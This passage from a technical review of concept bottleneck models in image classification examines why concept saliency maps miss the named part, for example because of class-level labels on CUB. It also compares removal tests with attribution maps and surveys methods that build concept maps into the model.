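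Raman and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. The locality intervention measure fell as the number of combinations rose, reaching 0.14 on CUB and COCO with half of them. But models trained on more combinations also had more training images, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Changing the labels

Furby and colleagues provide a better test, because their playing-card experiments change how the concepts vary and leave most other things alone. Each of their sets has 10,000 pictures of three cards on a random background, and the concepts are the cards. In the "random" set, any three of the 52 cards can appear together. In the "poker" set, the cards form hands from three-card poker, such as a pair or a flush, and many combinations are possible. In the "class-level" set, each hand always consists of the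 same three cards:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2, 3 and 4 of hearts |
| Three of a kind | 4 of clubs, diamonds and spades |
| Straight | 3 of hearts, 4 of clubs, 5 of diamonds |
| Flush | 4, 6 and 9 of diamonds |
| Pair | 5 of clubs, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |
| High card | 4 of spades, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |

All three sets have correct labels, and every labelled card is visible. The class-level cards therefore separate the effect of correlation from the effect of hidden parts, while CUB mixes the two.

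The networks had the same architecture and got more than 99.9% of concepts right on every set. The 70% to 80% of positive relevance on the right card, mentioned earlier, came from the random and poker sets. In the class-level set, that share was low for most concepts. The maps did highlight the right card for the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appear in two different hands.

This result is hard to explain by misleading maps alone, because a method that could not locate concepts would have failed on the random cards too. The attribution method, the architecture and the style of picture stayed the same, and the maps went wrong mainly where the labels did not require the network to tell the cards apart.

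One map's success was misleading. The map for the five of clubs placed a high share of its attribution on that card, but so did the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts, which should have highlighted their own cards. The five of clubs appears only in the pair, always with those two cards, so a network that recognises it can predict all three concepts. A map that highlights the right card is weak evidence if the maps for other concepts highlight the same card.

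The main card results come from LRP, not from any of the three gradient methods. In an appendix, Furby and colleagues also show Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and with SmoothGrad-Squared. They describe both as localising well on the varied cards, though the squared version highlighted the wrong card for one concept, and they give no scores for these maps. The appendix lists the noise for the cards as a standard deviation of 0, which would mean no smoothing and may be a misprint for the 0.2 they used on x-rays. They calculate relevance shares over the three cards only, which leaves out any relevance on the background.

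They repeated the comparison on chest x-rays from CheXpert, which has instance-level labels. To make class-level versions, they kept only the most common combination of three, four or five present concepts. In their example Guided Grad-CAM maps, the model with instance-level labels highlighted distinctly different areas for different concepts, while the class-level models highlighted much the same area for every present concept. Guided backpropagation is known to draw outlines regardless of what the network has learned, but this would affect both kinds of model alike, so it cannot explain the difference.

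The x-ray experiment shows less about whether the maps were in the right place. Even the best concepts had slightly under 40% of their positive relevance inside the radiologists' outlines. The instance-level model did better on some concepts, such as consolidation, and the class-level model on others, such as lung opacity. A model that uses one area for everything will score well on whichever concept lies there. The class-level sets were also much smaller (636 to 44,974 images, compared with 223,414). They gave identical labels to the concepts that were present, which is more extreme than anything in CUB. In an appendix, Furby and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad to the x-rays and describe the maps as noisy and often outside the outlines.

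### Tracing a score to its patch

All these map results depend on an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues avoided the need for one in their audit of CUB by building a concept predictor whose evidence is known exactly. Their network, BagNet-33, scores each 33-pixel-wide square of the photograph separately, using only the pixels inside it. A concept's score is the highest score of any square, so they can find where "black leg" came from by looking up which square scored highest.

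They trained this model once with class-level labels and once with the original annotations of each image. A result counts as correct if the centre of the winning square lies within about 34 pixels of the part's marked point, on an image of 224 by 224 pixels cropped around the bird. The share of correct results was:

| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
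| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the network used the head in place of the body, wing and tail. The head is very useful for recognising a species, and the species determines every label, so the network gained little from using other parts. The test included only photographs in which the part's marked point was visible, so the model missed parts that it could have used. With instance-level labels, it found the body and wing about twice as often. Its score for the head fell, probably because some of its earlier successes came from choosing the head for every part.

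The results for legs hardly improved and are no better than chance with either kind of label. A square chosen at random would land close enough about 7% to 10% of the time for a part well inside the picture, and less often for one near the edge. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that legs and tails are too small and too far from the centre, and that the grid of squares is coarse. Better labels may not be enough to make a model use the legs.

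Class-level labels agree with per-image annotations about 82% of the time, rising only to about 84% when the annotator was certain. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. Ordinary CBMs score about 95%, so we can infer without any map that they often predict what is typical of the species instead of what an annotator saw in the photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues compared the same CBM's predictions with the per-image annotations, its accuracy was 81%.

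Some of the gap may come from careless annotation, since only one crowd worker labelled each image and a good network could detect a feature that the worker missed. In about 64% of the conflicts, the worker reported a concept that the class-level label marked as absent, so hidden parts are not the main source of disagreement. Such conflicts can happen when only the males of a species have a red crown.

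An ordinary network has even more opportunity to use other parts, because it can combine evidence from the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues kept the same scoring design but replaced BagNet-33 with ResNet-50, whose outputs can depend on most or all of the image. Concept accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.8%. A simple classifier could then identify the species from the concept scores 72% of the time, up from 43%. The best classifier that used the annotators' concept labels reached only 37.5%. Most of the extra information about the species seems to come from outside any single patch, although the two networks differ in more than how much of the image they can use.

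### Concept scores that barely respond

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred body parts and measured the effect on concept scores. For the BagNet model with class-level labels, blurring the part named in the concept lowered the score by 0.437 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. This was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The drop was much larger for head concepts (0.755) than for other concepts (0.135), which fits the finding that the head supplied much of the evidence for the others.

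They applied the same test to a CEM, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and uses the vectors to predict the species. Blurring the named part lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random area and 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The blur evidently affected the vectors but left the concept scores almost unchanged. A map for a CEM's concept score can therefore be faithful and still not show what decided the species.

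Probabilities can make such drops look smaller than they are. A fall from 0.998 to 0.964 is only 0.034, but it cuts the odds from about 500 to 1 to about 27 to 1. The size of the drop is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison with an unrelated part, which had nearly the same effect on the same scale. Measuring logits would have avoided the problem.

### A correct diagnosis does not make the map correct

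On CUB, evidence from masking, from the labels and from traced patches shows that models trained with class-level labels often predict a concept without using the part it names. The model and its labels therefore probably account for much of the failure that Margeloiu and colleagues saw. Their models used different networks from those in the audit, but the same class-level labels.

This doesn't show that the maps Margeloiu and colleagues published are correct. If a model predicts leg colour from the head, a faithful map highlights the head, and a map that highlights the breast or the sky is wrong even though it correctly leaves out the leg. They did not hide the leg or the pixels their maps marked, so we can't tell from their pictures whether the maps are faithful. Their doubts about the saliency methods may also be justified.

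Maps and removal tests can disagree in both directions, as results from Yan and colleagues show. They compared hiding a concept's region with hiding areas of about the same size elsewhere on the same object, and recorded the change in the logit. For maps, they used Grad-CAM and counted a hit if a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the brightest point touched the region or, on CUB, contained the part's marked point. Two of their models gave these results:

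| Model and dataset | Map hits | Hiding the region lowers the score more than the controls do |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial CBM, FunnyBirds | 33.2% | 92.9% |
| Spatial CBM, CUB | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| CEM, CUB | 47.2% | 67.7% |
| CEM, CelebA | 86.8% | 53.8% |

The spatial CBM, trained here without information about regions, computes each concept score by averaging a grid of local scores. In the last column, a model whose output did not depend on the region would score about 50%. FunnyBirds contains images of synthetic birds, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

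On FunnyBirds, the model almost always depended on the right part, but two thirds of its maps missed that part and so were misleading. On CelebA, most of CEM's maps hit the right region, but hiding that region had only slightly more effect than hiding another part of the face. Hits were easy to get because the window covers 16% of the picture and many facial regions are large. On CUB, the two models depended on the named part to about the same extent, but one had more than twice as many map hits as the other.

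The FunnyBirds result is striking because the map describes this model's calculation almost exactly. The concept score is the average of the local scores, and Grad-CAM returns the positive part of those scores, apart from a constant. But the local scores come from the last layer of a vision transformer, where each position can contain information from the entire image. The network can move information about the foot to a position over the background and use it there. The map then correctly shows the position where the network used the information, but not the pixels it came from. Grad-CAM can have this problem in any network whose late layers mix distant parts of the image. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid it because they follow the calculation back to the pixels, though they have the other weaknesses of gradient-based maps.

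### A diagnostic sequence

Someone with a "black leg" map that misses the leg can find out which explanation applies by working through these steps:

1. Check the labels. Find out whether they are class-level, and train a small classifier to predict "black leg" from the other concept labels. If it succeeds almost every time, training gave the network little reason to use the leg.
2. Rule out simple faults in the map. Explain the concept's logit, repeat Integrated Gradients with a baseline of another colour, and confirm that the map changes when the network's weights are random.
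3. Hide the leg. Use at least 100 photographs in which the leg is visible and the model predicts the concept. For each one, also hide two areas of the same size elsewhere on the bird. Record the logits, and repeat with a second filling. Neither filling should be black.
4. Hide the area that the map marks most strongly outside the leg, with controls of that size.
5. If neither removal matters, hide both areas together.

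Step 3 is to count the photographs in which hiding the leg lowers the logit more than the average control does. If the leg made no difference, the count for 100 photographs would usually be between 40 and 60. These tests need only a few forward passes per photograph, which is less computation than one Integrated Gradients map takes.

| Hiding the leg | Hiding the marked area | Reading |
|---|---|---|
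| Matters | Does not matter | The model uses the leg, and the map is misleading |
| Does not matter | Matters | The model looks elsewhere, and the map is right about where |
| Matters | Matters | The model uses both, and the map is incomplete |
| Does not matter | Does not matter, but hiding both does | The two areas can substitute for each other |
| Does not matter | Does not matter, even together | The evidence is somewhere else or spread widely, and the map has not found it |

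In the last case, the user can hide the other body parts one at a time, starting with the head if the labels are class-level. If hiding an area raises the score, the fill colour has probably added evidence for the concept, and the user should try another colour before drawing a conclusion.

When the model does look elsewhere, the user can test whether the labels are responsible by training a second concept predictor with the same architecture. This one is trained on per-image labels, or on images in which leg colour varies independently of the rest of the bird, and the user then repeats step 3. If hiding the leg now affects the prediction, the old labels were the cause. If it still doesn't, the leg may be too small for the network to use, or the new labels may be too noisy, and the audit's results for legs suggest that this will happen quite often. If hiding the leg affects the prediction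 but the new map still misses the leg, the new model uses the leg and the attribution method fails to show it.

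## Training models whose concepts can be located

If a CBM's concept maps highlight the wrong regions, its developer can change the labels, the network or the training objective. Instance-level labels make the model less likely to rely on regions outside the concept. A patch-based network like the one Saralajew and colleagues used makes every score traceable but predicts concepts somewhat less accurately. When trained with class-level labels, it still used the head to predict concepts about other body parts. Most recent work keeps a standard backbone, the pretrained network that extracts features, and builds a map for each concept into the model.

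### Maps inside the model

The last layers of an image network produce a grid of feature vectors, often 7 by 7 or 16 by 16. Write $F(p)$ for the vector at cell $p$ of $n$ cells. A typical spatial CBM scores concept $c$ at every cell with the same weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$, an operation called a 1×1 convolution, and averages the results:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\big(w_c\cdot F(p) + b_c\big).$$

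The $n$ local scores form the concept map. The model computes them while making its prediction, so one forward pass gives the maps for all concepts, with no gradients and no baseline or noise level to choose. Post hoc methods compute a map separately, after the model has produced a score, and different methods can give different maps for the same score.

The formula gives the same $z_c$ if the model averages the feature vectors first and then applies the weights. An ordinary CBM with average pooling and a linear concept layer therefore already contains such a map. Displaying the map would not make it highlight the wing, because what it highlights depends on how the builder trains it.

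### Borrowing locations from CLIP

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) takes concept locations from CLIP, so its model, SALF-CBM, needs no human concept labels. A language model lists the concepts. A program then makes 49 copies of each training photograph, each with a red circle at a different grid position, so that CLIP gives the circled area more weight. The CLIP similarities between these copies and a phrase such as "striped wing" form a rough map of where the concept appears. A 1×1 convolution on the backbone learns to reproduce these maps, and a linear layer predicts the target from their pooled values. The CLIP maps need computing only once, which takes about 294,000 passes through CLIP for the 5,994 CUB training photographs.

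On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, SALF-CBM's maps had a mean IoU of 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 46.6% for Integrated Gradients. The concepts in this test were the classes themselves, phrased as "An image of a goose", so the result doesn't show whether the maps can locate parts of an object, such as the goose's wing. IoU also penalises speckled maps like those from Integrated Gradients. The main text reports no test that hides a concept's region, so the evidence for localisation comes only from the maps the model was trained to produce.

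The training objective is also weaker than it looks, because it does not directly require the wing's cell to be brighter than the head's cell in the same photograph. For each concept and grid cell, it compares values across photographs after removing their mean and scale. This rewards a cell for being brighter in photographs where CLIP's score there is higher.

Users can edit the maps by hand. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and raising the values of two concept maps over the lights corrected the prediction. But if the model uses average pooling, raising the same number of cells elsewhere in the picture would have had the same effect.

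CLIP may also be a poor source of supervision for parts. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compared its scores for a part's name on photographs of the same class with and without the part visible. On CUB, the average scores were 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it, while photographs of a class that never has the part scored 12.73. The score evidently depended much more on the class than on whether the part was visible. However, the photographs without the part include more close-ups, which may raise their scores.

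Their remedy, CHILI, splits CLIP's score into contributions from each attention head, a unit that moves information between image positions. It gives more weight to heads whose maps overlap well with concepts outlined in annotated images. It requires an outline of one concept per training image but does not retrain CLIP. For object parts on ImageNet, the mean IoU rose only from 46.2% to 47.7%.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also checked the scores without using the maps. They measured the probability that a photograph showing the part scores higher than one of the same class without it, where 0.5 is chance. CHILI raised this probability from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. This is a useful independent test because it uses unedited photographs, but on the bird photographs in CUB the improved score still hardly depends on whether the part is visible.

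The Locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues uses CLIP more selectively. It cuts the photograph into patches and uses CLIP to shortlist a few concepts for each one. Every concept also has a prototype, a feature vector that represents its typical appearance. The model learns the prototypes through an extra classification task, in which each patch may use only the prototypes on its shortlist. Another loss pulls the map of each patch's influence on a concept score towards the map of its similarity to that concept's prototype. Training needs class labels and a list of concepts from a language model, but no marked regions.

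That influence map is Grad-CAM before the removal of negative values, and Jeon and colleagues also use Grad-CAM to measure localisation. Their scores therefore mostly test whether training achieved its own objective. On CUB, the highlighted area contained the part's marked point for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% for the better of two earlier models. The mean IoU rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. These averages and the share of each part's box that the maps covered imply that the highlighted areas were roughly 1.7 times as large as before, and a larger area is more likely to include the point. The improvement was clearer on photographs of cars, where the IoU rose from 18.2% to 30.4%.

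Jeon and colleagues ran an independent test in which they blacked out the box around each part. Their model's concept scores fell to 79% of their original values on CUB, compared with 87% and 90% for the earlier models, and to 66% on photographs of skin disease, compared with 81% and 89%. Their model seems to depend more on the right region than the earlier models do, though the test had no control mask.

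### Concept labels without regions

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains on image-level concept labels, without masks. A 1×1 convolution produces the concept maps, and a separate branch compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. Cross-attention, a layer that uses one set of features to select from another, combines the maps and these comparisons into the concept scores. An entropy penalty encourages each position to respond to only a few concepts.

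Here the concept scores depend on a summary of the whole image as well as the built-in maps, so "striped wing" could score high because of information that its map does not show.

On RIVAL-10, a collection of everyday objects with outlined attributes, SL-CBM's concept maps had an IoU of 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of an earlier CBM explained with Grad-CAM. SL-CBM did better, 44.6% to 39.3%, on a variant that divides the overlap by the area of the map alone. Its maps were thus more often inside the region but covered less of it. (Both measures are weighted by classification accuracy.)

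Zhang and colleagues also masked images with the model's own maps and measured the change in the class probability. This tests whether a map keeps the evidence the model needs, but a wing map that highlighted the head would still pass if the model used the head to predict the wing. In an independent comparison, Yan and colleagues retrained SL-CBM on CUB with a different backbone. Its Grad-CAM maps hit the named part 24.3% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a sequential CBM. They did not score SL-CBM's own maps, so the result may not fully apply to those.

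### Training on marked regions

The Evidence-Aligned CBM of Yan and colleagues computes each concept score as the average of a map, as in the formula above. It adds three losses for training images with marked regions:

- *Matching*: the average feature vector inside the region must resemble the weights of its own concept more than those of other concepts.
- *Grounding*: the local scores should be positive inside the region and negative outside.
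- *Perturbation*: hiding the region should lower the concept score more than hiding other parts of the same object does.

The model needs the regions only for training. Yan and colleagues trained it with different combinations of these losses, which makes it possible to see what each one changes. On CUB, one training run of each gave:

| Region losses | Map hits | Hiding the part lowers the score more than the controls do | Species accuracy |
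|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 86.1% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 86.5% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 85.9% |

The second row gives reason for caution about built-in maps in general, because training moved nearly all the maps onto the right part without making the concept scores any more likely to depend on it. In the third row, which used the perturbation loss alone, the scores came to depend on the right part, but most maps still missed it. Reporting only map hits would have made the second row look like a complete success and the third like a failure.

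The removal test is better evidence for the full model than the model's maps are. The test is not fully independent of training, because the model trained on a similar task, but it filled the hidden region with a uniform colour instead of the blurred, noisy mixture used in training. The result was weaker on PACO-LVIS, a collection of everyday objects with outlined parts, where the full model passed on 78.2% of pairs. Without the region losses, the model passed on 57.1%.

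Marking regions takes a lot of work, so Yan and colleagues also trained with masks on only 5% of the images. For CUB that is 200 photographs, and the hit rate was 81.7%. When the other 95% had no concept labels either, the hit rate was 85.5%. The removal results come from models trained with all the masks, so it is unclear whether a few hundred masks would also make the scores depend on the right parts.

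### The cost in accuracy

Models whose concepts can be located lose little accuracy in most of these experiments. The rows below use different backbones and settings, so models are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Species accuracy on CUB | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SALF-CBM | 74.4% | 76.0%, the same backbone without concepts |
| CBM with CHILI | 64.9% | 65.1%, the same CBM with CLIP's full score |
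| Locality-aware CBM | 75.2% | 73.2% and 76.5%, two earlier CBMs |
| SL-CBM | 60.9% | 58.9% and 51.2%, two earlier CBMs |
| Evidence-Aligned CBM | 85.9% | 86.2%, the same model without region losses |

The backbone can affect accuracy more than the method does. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the Evidence-Aligned CBM reached only 54.3% on CUB, while a linear classifier on the same backbone reached 67.1%. Yan and colleagues did not report results for that CBM without its region losses, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to those losses.

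### Where a deep feature gets its information

All these maps rely on the assumption that a cell in the upper left of the grid describes the upper left of the photograph, but in a deep network that cell may depend on the whole photograph. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calls this assumed correspondence "dubious". The paper is about prototype networks, which classify a photograph by comparing its parts with patches from training images, but the objection applies equally to concept maps.

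Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, measured the damage. Two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, show their evidence by enlarging a small similarity map to the size of the photograph. The researchers compared these enlarged maps with SmoothGrad multiplied by the input and with PRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for prototype networks. They deleted up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. They also counted how often the highlighted pixels missed the bird almost entirely. For ProtoTree on CUB test photographs, the results were:

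| Map | Average similarity left during deletion | Highlights almost entirely off the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged built-in map | 95% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrad × input | 82% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 65% | 0.5% |

The deletion test suggests that the model mostly used the bird, and that the built-in maps wrongly indicated that it often compared backgrounds. The differences were much smaller for ProtoPNet, which Xu-Darme and colleagues trained on photographs cropped around the bird. These photographs contain less background for a poor map to highlight.

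One reply to the objection is to limit which pixels can affect each cell. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* calculates exactly which pixels every unit depends on and restricts this area to about the size of an object part. The patch-based network in the CUB audit follows the same principle. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) keeps the full network and changes the training. In a second pass, the model receives only the area where a prototype's map was strongest, and a loss encourages it to produce the same map as before. A cell that relied on pixels outside that area would no longer have them as input.

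A third approach, the perturbation loss of Yan and colleagues, makes the score depend on the named part even if the backbone mixes information from distant pixels. But a cell over the wing can still use the head as well, and only limiting the cell's receptive field completely prevents this.

### Gradient methods as a check

Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients can show which pixels a built-in map depends on, because they trace the calculation back to the input. Xu-Darme and colleagues explained the score of the cell with the highest similarity, and the same procedure works for a concept map. The user finds the brightest cell for "striped wing" and computes a SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients map for that cell's local score. If this map highlights the head instead of the wing, the cell's position is misleading. To check the whole concept, the user explains the pooled logit $z_c$,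 whose Integrated Gradients map is, by linearity, the average of the maps for all the cells.

This check is most useful with transformers and deep convolutional networks, whose grid cells can depend on distant pixels. It also helps when a part is smaller than a grid cell, or when information can bypass the map, as in SL-CBM, since the gradient of the final concept score includes paths both through the map and around it. An ordinary CBM may have no built-in map, so comparing it fairly with a spatial CBM requires applying the same post hoc method to both. With a patch-based network, the check is needed only to see which pixels within the winning patch mattered.

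A gradient map should not automatically be trusted over the built-in one. In the ProtoTree test, SmoothGrad was more faithful than the enlarged map but clearly less faithful than PRP. Integrated Gradients can miss a black leg because of its baseline. If the two maps disagree about "striped wing", the removal tests in the diagnostic sequence can show which is more faithful.
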